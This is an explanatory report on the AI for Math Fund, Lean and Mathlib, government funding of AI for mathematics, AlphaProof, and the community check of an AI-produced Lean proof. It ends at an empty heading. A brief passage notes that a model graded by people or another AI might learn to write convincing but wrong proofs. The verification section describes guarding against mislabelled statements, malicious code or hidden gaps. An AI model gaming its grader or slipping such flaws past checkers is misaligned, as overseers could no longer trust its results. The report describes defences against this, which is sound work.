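# The AI for Math Fund and the case for philanthropic funding of AI for science

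## What the AI for Math Fund is and what it pays for

The AI for Math Fund is a philanthropic programme that pays researchers to build open software, datasets and methods for using artificial intelligence in mathematics. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., runs the fund. The algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets supplies the money and has committed $31.5 million since December 2024. The fund's premise is that some work would help the whole field, but no single laboratory has reason to do it. The first round mostly funded tools and data for formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step.

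### Formal proof, Lean and Mathlib

An ordinary mathematical proof is written in prose and symbols and leaves out steps an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in a precise language, and a computer checks each one against the axioms and the rules of logic. Software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant. Isabelle and Rocq are two examples, but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which is also a programming language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recounts that Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft and persuaded the company to make the code open source.

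Take the theorem that 2 is a prime number. In Lean it can look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem two_is_prime : Nat.Prime 2 := Nat.prime_two
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the shared, open library of definitions and theorems in Lean. In the second line, the statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof follows. The proof only cites `Nat.prime_two`, because Mathlib already contains the result under that name. If the 2 in the statement were changed to a 4, Lean would report an error because the cited theorem would no longer match the statement. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) uses the same theorem to distinguish Lean itself, which includes the natural numbers, from Mathlib, which adds the definition of a prime.

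Longer proofs use tactics, which are commands that generate the underlying logical steps automatically. For instance, the tactic `linarith` proves linear inequalities. An author can postpone a step by writing `sorry` in its place, and Lean will then accept the claim without proof, according to the introduction to Lean in *Construction-Verification* (2026).

The computer checks the proof, but usually a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example on his Xena blog in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He presents a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³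 + 0³ = 0³.

Mathlib had 281,979 theorems, 133,810 definitions and 772 contributors in July 2026, according to official statistics cited in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). It covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate study, but only selected research topics, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). A researcher may therefore find that it lacks the definitions needed even to state a new theorem. Several of the fund's grants address that shortage.

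Formalizing a proof by hand is slow. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language, removes most of that labour. Hales dates its arrival as a practical tool to 2026 and cites as one milestone Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that AI produced in 11 days. The fund chose its first grantees in 2025, before this change, so some of their proposals describe formalizing research mathematics as a job for specialists.

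### The people and the money

Renaissance Philanthropy sets up time-limited funds, each based on a thesis about what a field needs and led by experts in that field. When it announced the AI for Math Fund with XTX in December 2024, chief executive Tom Kalil said he hoped that combining AI with mathematics would advance mathematics, the reasoning ability of AI systems, and the writing of code whose correctness a machine can verify.

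XTX Markets, founded by Alex Gerko, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments, and its research teams include people trained in pure mathematics. The firm's philanthropy focuses on mathematics education and research, and it has committed more than £350 million to charity since 2020. Separately from the fund, Gerko gave $10 million in 2025 to the organization that develops Lean and to a new Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy.

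*AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024) named seven outside advisers to the fund: Anima Anandkumar, Jia Deng, Simon Frieder, Mike Frumkin, Albert Q. Jiang, Terence Tao and Sean Welleck. Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), is the best known of them among mathematicians.

XTX first committed $9.2 million. Applicants had until 10 January 2025 to send a brief application, and the organizers then invited some of them to write full proposals. The fund received 280 applications, many of them strong, so XTX roughly doubled the money to $18 million, according to both UCLA and Tao. The organizers had planned to announce their decisions in April 2025, but the list of 29 grants came out on 17 September.

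Those figures give an acceptance rate of about 10% and a mean grant of about $620,000. Teams that reached the second stage probably had better odds, since the 280 appear to include every first-stage application. The mean is not strictly a typical award, because individual grants could be as large as $1 million. A group led by the University of Sheffield received about $1 million for AI assistants to the proof assistant Isabelle, according to the university's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*.

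A further $13.5 million followed in March 2026, bringing the total to $31.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) set aside $10.5 million of the new money for a new round of grants and $3 million for small grants and field-building, meaning work that brings more people into the area. The press release's date of 5 March 2025 must be a mistake, because the release discusses the 2025 winners and gives an application deadline of 30 March 2026. If the new grants are about as large as the old ones, $10.5 million will pay for roughly 17.

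### The rules

To qualify, a project must be less likely to happen in a "business-as-usual scenario" and must have the potential to advance the field as a whole. The first criterion concerns additionality, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so reviewers have to estimate what universities, companies and volunteers would do without the fund.

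Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* requires grantees to make all code, datasets and research outputs open-access and to post preprints in public repositories. This makes a grantee's software or data close to a public good, which private firms tend to underfund because anyone can use it without using it up. The grants run from $100,000 to $1 million and support 12 to 24 months of work. Individuals and teams anywhere in the world may apply, and the first call was also open to companies.

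The fund has stated its premise in two ways. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, which lists the 2025 winners, the organizers wrote that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive" to do the work. In the March 2026 release, they wrote only that such projects were unlikely to come from any single laboratory. The newer wording is a prediction that doesn't explain why a laboratory wouldn't do the work, so it is also consistent with a company having a strong incentive to build a tool but keeping it private.

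### The 2025 portfolio

Renaissance Philanthropy sorts the first 29 grants into five categories: dataset development, better interaction between mathematicians and proof software, improvements in core functionality and coverage, field-building, and high-ambition "moonshots". The Sheffield assistants for Isabelle fit the interaction category. A project to turn undergraduate exercises into levels of a Lean game seems to be field-building. One of the more speculative grants supports a University of Cambridge team studying new model architectures that might build the symmetries of mathematical objects into the AI system.

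Most of the funded projects involve Lean. On the day of the announcement, Lean developer Kim Morrison counted 17 abstracts (59%) that explicitly mention it, in a thread on the Lean community's chat server (Morrison, Gadgil and colleagues, 2025, *AI for Math fund projects*). This is a minimum, because one grantee replied that Lean was a big part of a project whose abstract doesn't mention it. The fund is therefore largely a bet on Lean and its library, although it also supports work with Isabelle and Rocq.

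### Linking Lean to a database of number theory

Two grants fund work connecting Lean to existing mathematical resources. David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia are linking Mathlib to the L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases* compares Mathlib's roughly 100,000 results with more than a billion concrete statements in the LMFDB. Mathlib has grown since, but the LMFDB still has over 3,500 statements for each theorem in Mathlib's July 2026 total.

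Nobody is going to write a billion formal proofs, so the team plans to start with formal definitions of the objects in the database, beginning with elliptic curves, number fields and modular forms. It will then make the database's facts available inside Mathlib as assertions without proofs, and build tactics that let a person or an AI system search them. Roe argues for this order of work in MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* on the grounds that a search for a proof may consider vastly more facts than the finished proof uses. Only the facts used in the finished proof need formalizing. Until someone formally proves a database entry, any theorem that depends on it is only as reliable as the entry.

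Sutherland's example is the "3-5 trick" in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles studied elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and attached to each curve one algebraic object for the prime 3 and another for the prime 5. He needed at least one of the two to be irreducible, meaning that it does not break down into simpler pieces. If both broke down, the elliptic curve would correspond to a point with rational coordinates on a different curve, X₀(15). That curve has only finitely many rational points, and none of them comes from a semistable elliptic curve, the kind Wiles was treating. Standard algebra software confirms this easily, but Sutherland says that proving it with pencil and paper is not realistic and that formalizing it may not be easy either. The LMFDB stores facts like this, which together took thousands of years of processor time to compute.

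### Linking Lean to an algebra system

Anton Leykin of Georgia Tech and colleagues at South Carolina, Warwick and Cornell are working on the other link, between Lean and Macaulay2, a computer algebra system that researchers use for calculations with polynomials. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025) describes the team's plans for an interface that needs no external tools and a small specialized language inside Lean. Lean users could then write tactics that call Macaulay2's algorithms, and Macaulay2 users could turn their computations into formal proofs with some help from AI.

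Such a link is useful because an answer is often much easier to check than to find. Suppose that x + y = 0 and the goal is to prove x² − y² = 0. This follows from the identity x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). An algebra system can search for the multiplier x − y, and the proof assistant only has to expand the product and compare the two sides. With dozens of polynomials in many variables, the search can take a great deal of computation, but the check still only requires multiplying out. If a bug makes the algebra system return a wrong multiplier, the check fails, so the proof assistant does not accept a false theorem.

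### Buzzard's dataset of theorem statements

Kevin Buzzard's grant pays for writing theorem statements, without their proofs, in Lean. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes a planned public collection of hundreds of recent theorems from leading journals such as the *Annals of Mathematics*. Jasutan reports in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* that the two-year grant funds four postgraduate researchers.

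Even stating a result in Lean is often difficult at the research frontier. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A recent attempt just to state it in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks several of the definitions. Buzzard's team has to write such definitions as it goes, and many of them are now in Mathlib, where anyone can use them. AI systems can also try to prove the finished statements or translate the published proofs into Lean.

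This grant has also produced a substantial published dataset of formalised theorem statements. The team had about ten statements in December 2025, judging by an exchange between Ilin, Buzzard and Marti (2025) in *a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements*. By October 2026 it had released 50 and called for others to add more in Xena's *The Annals Challenge*. These cover the main results of 50 of the 207 papers that the *Annals* published between 2020 and mid-2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). That is still well short of the "hundreds" in the proposal. Buzzard expects the rest to be hard to formalise because many of those theorems concern objects that Mathlib does not yet define.

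### A theory of proof search

Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton are working on the search for proofs. UCLA describes the goal as a new theoretical framework with scalable search algorithms, and two test cases.

One test case is Boolean satisfiability. A formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. To prove that no choice works, one can use a single rule, resolution: from "A or x" and "B or not x", infer "A or B". For example, a formula might contain the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y". Resolving the first two on x gives "y", and resolving that with "not y" leaves an empty clause, which is a contradiction, so the formula has no solution. Each step is trivial to check, but it is hard to choose which clauses to combine when there are thousands, and for some formulas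 even the shortest resolution proof is enormous.

The other is Sidorenko's conjecture, which UCLA described at the time of the award as a major open problem in combinatorics. It concerns the probability of finding a small pattern of points and edges in a large network. The pattern's points fall into two groups, and its e edges run only between the groups. In the network, two random points share an edge with probability p. The conjecture is that if the pattern's points are placed at random in the network, all e edges coincide with edges of the network with probability at least pᵉ. For a square, which has four edges, and p = 1/2, that is at least 1/16. A random network gives about pᵉ, so the conjecture is in effect that no network of the same density gives a lower probability than a random one. Meka and Kothari plan to apply machine learning to the conjecture.

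### Seed grants, fellowships and the 2026 round

Since March 2026 the fund has also offered smaller seed grants of up to $100,000 for early prototypes, datasets, software experiments and events. It accepts applications for these at any time. According to Technion's *Renaissance Foundation* notice, the grants last 12 months and are meant to test ideas that might grow into larger projects.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* offered students seven ten-week placements within existing grants, from June to August 2026, with stipends of $20,000 to $30,000. The host projects included Buzzard's dataset, the Isabelle assistants and the Lean game. Fellows on Buzzard's project were to use autoformalization tools, although the original plan had relied on "dedicated expert formalization".

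Decisions on the main 2026 round were due in August 2026, but as of early December no list of winners appears to be public. In October 2026, XTX awarded £5 million outside the fund for a new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics under Buzzard, one of the fund's first grantees (Imperial College London, *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial*, 2026).

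## Does the fund fill a gap left by government?

The case for the fund is an argument about public goods. A company that improves a shared library such as Mathlib bears the whole cost, while its competitors get the same improvement free. Academic groups have less reason to do this work than to pursue new results, because universities reward new results more than documentation or software repairs. Both points support Renaissance Philanthropy's premise that there are useful projects that no laboratory has a reason to do.

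Public spending supports the opposing view that government left no gap for the fund to fill. Public goods are the textbook case for government funding, and the U.S. government was already paying for this field. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, opened a programme for AI and formal proof nine months before the fund began. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the U.S. military's agency for high-risk research, opened another while the fund was still choosing its first grantees. The fund could therefore be unnecessary even if laboratories have no incentive of their own to do this work, because an agency can give them one by offering to pay.

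### Why additionality is hard to observe

The disagreement is about additionality, meaning whether a project would have happened without the grant. Reviewers can only estimate this, because they cannot observe what would have happened otherwise, and the finished software looks the same either way. Suppose a project costs $620,000, the fund's average grant. If nobody else would have paid, the fund bought a whole additional project for that sum. If the project had a 60% chance of finding money elsewhere, the grant raised its chances by only 40 percentage points, so the fund in effect paid $1.55 million ($620,000 ÷ 0.4) for each project that would not otherwise have existed.

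The fund turned down about 250 applications, and tracking the projects that narrowly missed could provide some evidence. If most of them went ahead anyway, the winning projects probably would have gone ahead without a grant too. No such comparison appears to be public, and it would miss differences in timing, since a grant may bring forward a tool that somebody would have built two years later. The next best evidence is what other funders offered at the time and what they left out.

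### DARPA's expMath

In April 2025, DARPA called for proposals for its Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) programme, which has two technical areas. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) describes the programme's aim as developing an AI collaborator that speeds up mathematics by orders of magnitude.

Teams in technical area 1 build the AI systems. One of their tasks is decomposition, which means finding a set of lemmas (intermediate results) that together prove a theorem. For example, take the theorem that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. It follows from three lemmas:

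- Among three consecutive whole numbers, at least one is even.
- Among three consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of 3.
- A number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

Each lemma is easier than the theorem, and a mathematician can reuse it elsewhere. Finding the right lemmas is slow manual work in research mathematics. The other task is translating in both directions between ordinary mathematical language and a formal language such as Lean.

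Teams in technical area 2 design the tests. DARPA suggested taking a published paper and removing one or more lemmas. In the example above, a tester might delete the third lemma. The system would have to work out what was missing, state it formally, prove it and explain the proof in ordinary language. An equivalent lemma would also count. The tests must include lemmas that were not in the system's training data, since otherwise it could reproduce them. The material ranges from graduate textbooks to research papers, and DARPA named partial differential equations, number theory and computational complexity as areas to cover.

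The target is to have the systems supply and prove the right lemmas in 90% of test problems, in a hundredth of the time a graduate student would need by hand. The programme runs for 36 months, with an evaluation every six months. Even a system that met the target might choose lemmas poorly when working on an unsolved problem, because a paper with one lemma missing still shows where the gap is and roughly what must fill it.

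DARPA strongly encourages open-source licences but, unlike the fund, does not require open release. Its reviewers consider whether a bidder's intellectual property terms would let other researchers build on the work.

The programme also leaves out some work that the fund supports. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that teams building systems must find their own training data, that evaluations will focus on fully automated systems, and that the agency is not studying how mathematicians and AI work together. The fund has separate categories for datasets and for interaction between mathematicians and proof software.

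DARPA lists 13 teams, all at American universities. Eleven are building systems, and Cornell and the University of California, Irvine, are evaluating them. The agency held the opening meeting in March 2026. It has not announced a total budget, but three of the awards are public:

- UCLA's team has $5 million over three years for an open-source platform that works with Lean and Isabelle, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026).
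- The University of Maryland and MIT have $2.6 million. As University of Maryland's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI* describes it, the team will record experts' failed attempts as well as their successful strategies and use both to train AI.
- Irvine and the University of Southern California also have $2.6 million, as UCI Mathematics (2026) announced. According to UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI*, they will measure how AI tools affect the work of expert mathematicians on unsolved problems.

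These awards total $10.2 million, about as much as the fund set aside for its whole 2026 grant round. If the other ten teams received similar amounts on average, expMath would cost about $44 million. This is a rough guess, since universities may be more likely to publicize large awards.

Terence Tao, who advises the fund, is also a member of UCLA's DARPA team. DARPA's solicitation cites conversations with Tao and two other mathematicians as evidence that leading researchers favour AI and formal methods. An adviser who knows both programmes can help the fund avoid paying for work that DARPA already covers. But the overlap also means the two funders' similar views of what mathematics needs are not fully independent.

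### The National Science Foundation

The NSF programme is harder to reconcile with a gap in government funding. The agency announced Artificial Intelligence, Formal Methods, and Mathematical Reasoning (AIMing) in March 2024, after a National Academies workshop on the subject in June 2023. AIMing invited work on proof assistants, AI for conjecture and proof, and training data for mathematical reasoning (NSF 2024). These are close to the fund's priorities.

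NSF planned to spend $5 million to $6 million a year on six to ten awards. Its three scheduled competitions would total $15 million to $18 million, roughly the size of the fund's first round. Every project had to combine mathematicians with computational scientists. One award went to a collaboration between Caltech, Brigham Young University and UCLA, which will use mathematics to make AI models more interpretable and controllable, according to UCLA's *Professors Guido Montúfar and Deanna Needell receive NSF AIMing grant*. This work is quite different from building tools for mathematicians, but another NSF award, which may or may not belong to AIMing, does pay for practical formalization tools.

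AIMing's last scheduled deadline was in February 2026, and NSF has since archived the programme. In August the agency moved most of its mathematics funding into a single call with an expected budget of $200 million. NSF's *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)* (2026) invites applicants to contribute formal definitions, libraries, benchmarks and other enabling tools but reserves no money for them, so a proposal to extend Mathlib may have to compete with proposals in topology or statistics. Spending 3% of the budget on such work would match AIMing's highest planned annual spending.

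NSF also funds the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon University, a three-year pilot directed by Jeremy Avigad. The award runs from September 2025 to August 2028. NSF's *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics* lists an estimated total of $6.6 million, of which the agency has committed $4.1 million so far. The Simons Foundation, a private funder, also supports the institute, according to Insight Into Academia's *New AI-Focused Mathematics Institute Launches at Carnegie Mellon with NSF Backing*.

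ICARM gives mathematicians technical help and runs summer schools and workshops. In October 2025 it joined an older institute in Berkeley for a week of formalizing partial differential equations in Lean (Roberts, 2026, *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*). The fund calls this kind of work field-building.

### Comparing the funders

| | Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund | DARPA's expMath | NSF's AIMing | NSF's 2026 mathematics call |
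|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $31.5 million since December 2024 | No published total | $5–6 million a year planned | $200 million for most of mathematics |
| Award size | $100,000 to $1 million; smaller seed grants | $2.6–5 million in three known awards | $500,000 to $1.2 million | No fixed size; average of $333,000 to $500,000 expected |
| Months from call to award | About 9 | About 11 | Unclear | Unclear; applications accepted at any time |
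| Eligibility by country | Worldwide | Any country, subject to export and security rules | U.S. institutions only | U.S. institutions only |
| Openness | Required | Strongly encouraged | Standard NSF conditions | Standard NSF conditions |
| Upkeep of shared software | Not a stated purpose | Not a stated purpose | Not a stated purpose | Invites new libraries and tools; does not mention upkeep |

The timetables are only weak evidence that philanthropy is much faster than government. The fund's first round ran from 5 December 2024 to 17 September 2025, according to Renaissance Philanthropy. DARPA's ran from 30 April 2025 to 21 March 2026, less than six weeks longer. (An amended version of the expMath solicitation is dated 3 March 2025, but DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* entry in the federal grants database confirms the April date.) After the application deadline, both sets of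 applicants waited about 250 days, though the fund's applicants had to write their full proposals during that time and DARPA's had already submitted theirs. One round from each funder is also very little evidence.

The fund's strongest claim to filling a gap left by government is probably its support for researchers outside the United States. Kevin Buzzard in London and the Isabelle team in Sheffield could not have applied to AIMing through their own universities. They could have joined a bid to DARPA, but its list includes only American universities. British funders might still have supported them. The claim is weaker for projects such as Raghu Meka and Pravesh Kothari's work on proof search at UCLA and Princeton, because AIMing explicitly covered that subject.

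Upkeep is a clearer gap. Lean and Mathlib need people to review contributions, fix faults and keep old proofs working as the software changes. Upkeep is not a stated purpose of any of the four programmes in the table. Alex Gerko's separate $10 million gift comes closer to meeting the need. Renaissance Philanthropy says it was split equally between Mathlib and the Lean FRO. An FRO, or focused research organization, is a time-limited nonprofit built like a start-up to produce one piece of scientific infrastructure. The Mathlib Initiative is hiring professional reviewers because volunteers cannot keep up with the library's growth. Gerko's gift is good evidence for philanthropy in general but weaker evidence for the fund, whose own grants end after one or two years.

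AI companies have also begun to pay for some shared work. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are partners, and one aim is to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported that OpenAI pledged its $5 million after a backlash from mathematicians. An AI company can therefore have a reason to support the field even when it cannot keep the benefits to itself, if it needs mathematicians' goodwill or their help checking its results.

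### How quickly the premises aged

In the 2025 solicitation, DARPA wrote that existing AI efforts were aimed at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and called translation between ordinary mathematics and proof software "exceedingly difficult". Less than a year later, in his February 2026 slides *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, DARPA's expMath programme manager, Patrick Shafto, described "amazing progress" toward autoformalization during 2025. He credited four start-ups: Math Inc., Harmonic, Logical Intelligence and Axiom. All four presented their work at the programme's opening meeting in March 2026.

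Shafto also sketched a tentative timeline in which AI would reach the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each, in 2027 or 2028. That guess proved too cautious. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists the Navier–Stokes problems and the Riemann hypothesis among those resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI. DARPA had named both as topics for its tests.

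The change also affects additionality. In early 2025, a reviewer could reasonably judge that nobody would formalize a certain body of research without a grant. But by the time the grantee finished, an AI system might be able to do much of the same work in days, so the grant could have made little lasting difference. DARPA's three-year awards are more exposed to this risk than the fund's shorter ones, although evaluations every six months let the agency adjust.

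Some needs have lasted better. Shafto listed four remaining challenges for large-scale autoformalization:

- checking that a formal statement means the same as the original
- filling in the steps that a human author left out
- making sure that the formal proof really proves the result
- translating formal proofs back into something people can use

In one of Shafto's examples, the formal version of a single theorem involved 39 definitions and lemmas, while the whole paper it came from had only 19. Brune and van Erven borrow Tao's description of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance" and argue that mathematicians should now put more effort into explaining results and building shared formal libraries. If they are right, the fund's work on definitions and databases should stay valuable longer than projects that mainly produce proofs.

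### Would the case carry over to other sciences?

Tom Kalil said in March 2026 that Renaissance Philanthropy's partnership with XTX was inspiring more investment in formalization in computer science, physics and quantum science. How far this funding model can spread depends largely on how easily researchers can check results.

An AI system can produce a thousand attempts at a proof, and a proof assistant can reject the bad ones without a laboratory or an expert. The same check lets Mathlib accept proofs from strangers, although reviewers still have to judge whether the definitions are right and the material is useful. A chemist with a thousand AI-designed molecules has to make and test them, which takes equipment, materials and time, and a second laboratory may get a different answer. Software could formally check the calculations in the chemist's paper, but not whether the measurements were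 accurate.

Fields close to mathematics are therefore the best candidates. Shafto's slides list quantum computing as amenable to formalization, because much of its theory already consists of precise definitions and theorems. They list behavioural science as not amenable, because its theories are too limited to show what to formalize. Shafto nevertheless saw the biggest potential gain there and suggested starting with preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. A computer could then check whether the finished analysis followed the plan, but not whether the underlying theory was true.

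The public-goods argument applies to more fields than the argument that results are easy to check. NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics* cites AI's success in predicting how proteins fold as a precedent for mathematics. Those systems learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories over decades and placed in a public archive. Biology benefited from this open dataset even though its entries were harder to check than proofs. A similar fund for an experimental science would have to pay for laboratory work as well as software, so grants of the same size would not go as far.

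## Open tools and the AI laboratories' own systems

AI companies now produce formal proofs much faster than grant-funded teams. Kevin Buzzard has £1 million of British public money to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over five years, and he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Anthropic's AI formalized a complete proof in 11 days, although Buzzard wonders in Xena's *FLT* (2026) whether the company spent more than he did. One objection to the AI for Math Fund is therefore that a better theorem prover developed with a grant may be obsolete before the grant ends.

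The opposing view is that the laboratories' systems depend on open tools that the laboratories do not maintain. A system that writes formal proofs needs a language to write them in, a program to check them, and a library that defines the objects they are about. Most AI companies use Lean and Mathlib for all three. The programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery called Lean the "de facto choice" for AI systems that reason about mathematics (quoted in Lean FRO, 2026). As with any public good, each company has a reason to let others pay for these tools.

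### How AlphaProof works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a good example of this dependence. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the method. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a reward when one succeeds, and adjusts itself to make success more likely.

The system first needs problems to practise on. Few existed in Lean, so DeepMind trained a language model, the formalizer network, to translate ordinary mathematics problems into formal statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts their number at 80 million. Even a mistranslated problem is usually a definite mathematical statement, so the system can learn from trying to prove it.

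A separate model, the solver network, then searches for proofs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this to a game in which the position is the current goal and the facts proved so far, and each move is a Lean tactic. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One tactic splits the goal into two cases, n even and n odd, and further tactics prove each case. The network learns which moves tend to lead to a proof, much as DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go.

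Lean's checker supplies the reward, which is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. The system therefore gets no reward for wrong proofs that look convincing, which it might learn to write if people or another AI graded its work.

For a very hard problem, every attempt may score 0, which leaves the network with nothing to learn from. AlphaProof therefore generates many variants of the problem and trains on those. If the problem is to prove something for all positive integers, one variant might cover only prime numbers and another might have a weaker conclusion. Some variants are easy enough to solve, and the techniques that solve them may also work on the original.

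At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that solving four of the six problems was equivalent to a silver medal, a level AI had not reached before. In their *Nature* paper, the researchers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia (2025). By May 2026 a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, had proved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to a timeline from the Lean FRO.

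### What DeepMind gave back

DeepMind published AlphaProof's method but does not appear to have released the trained networks. It did release a collection of Olympiad problems stated in Lean. It also published AlphaProof's solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, but only as PDFs. Eric Wieser, a co-author of the AlphaProof paper, explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that DeepMind chose PDFs deliberately because a researcher had worried about leakage. Future models trained on the solutions could score well on a Putnam benchmark without being able to find the proofs themselves. The fund's rule that grantees must publish all their data carries the same risk.

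Some outside mathematicians have evidently had access to the system, since *Nature* published a commentary called "Mathematicians put AI model AlphaProof to the test". But DeepMind can withdraw that access, whereas anyone can keep a copy of open software.

DeepMind's most useful contribution to the field is probably Formal Conjectures, an open collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean, which it started in August 2025. Outsiders can add to it, and the 10,000-line attempt to state the Hodge conjecture is one of their proposals. Buzzard's dataset is very similar but covers theorems that mathematicians have already proved. Formal Conjectures is a clear counterexample to the fund's original claim that no laboratory has the incentive to do such work. A laboratory that wants hard targets for its own systems has a good reason to publish a list and let experts improve it.

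### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best test of both views came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines whose only direct dependency was Mathlib.

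The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities applied four criteria that Buzzard had published nine days earlier. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks and posted the results. Buzzard and Sutherland both hold grants from the fund, but for other projects.

The communities first confirmed that the formal statement was the right one. Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must return something for every input.)

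This step can be much harder without Mathlib. The start-up Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the more exotic groups in those definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

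The next check was whether the code compiled. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and dozens of other people got the same result. Large proofs can be hard to compile. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic.

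The communities also had to confirm that the code proved the statement they had vetted. In 17 million lines, an author could accidentally or deliberately give a familiar name to a different statement. The checkers therefore wrote a separate file containing the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs, `comparator` and `con-leche`, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the hypothesis in that file. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies, so nobody had altered Mathlib's definitions.

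Finally, the proof had to be valid even if Lean had a fault. This was a concern because Lean's developers had published a post-mortem in August 2026 on a bug in the kernel, the core program that checks each logical step. The communities exported the proof as about 62 gigabytes of inert data, so that malicious code in the source could not interfere. They ran several checkers by different authors in different programming languages. One, written in Rust, accepted the proof after 28 minutes. `con-leche` took just over three minutes, and it comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry` or an extra assumption.

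An older version of `con-leche` could not handle one definition in the proof, and another checker reached its step limit on five modules, but they passed after Sutherland raised it. Neither problem was a sign of an error. Sutherland used Anthropic's own Claude Code to run the checks, but he published the files and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks.

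The episode supports both views. No small grant for a theorem prover would have produced this proof. But certifying it took only a day because a trusted statement and open checking software already existed. Anthropic has the money to build private equivalents, but mathematicians would have less reason to believe a company that used its own definitions and checker to approve its own proof.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

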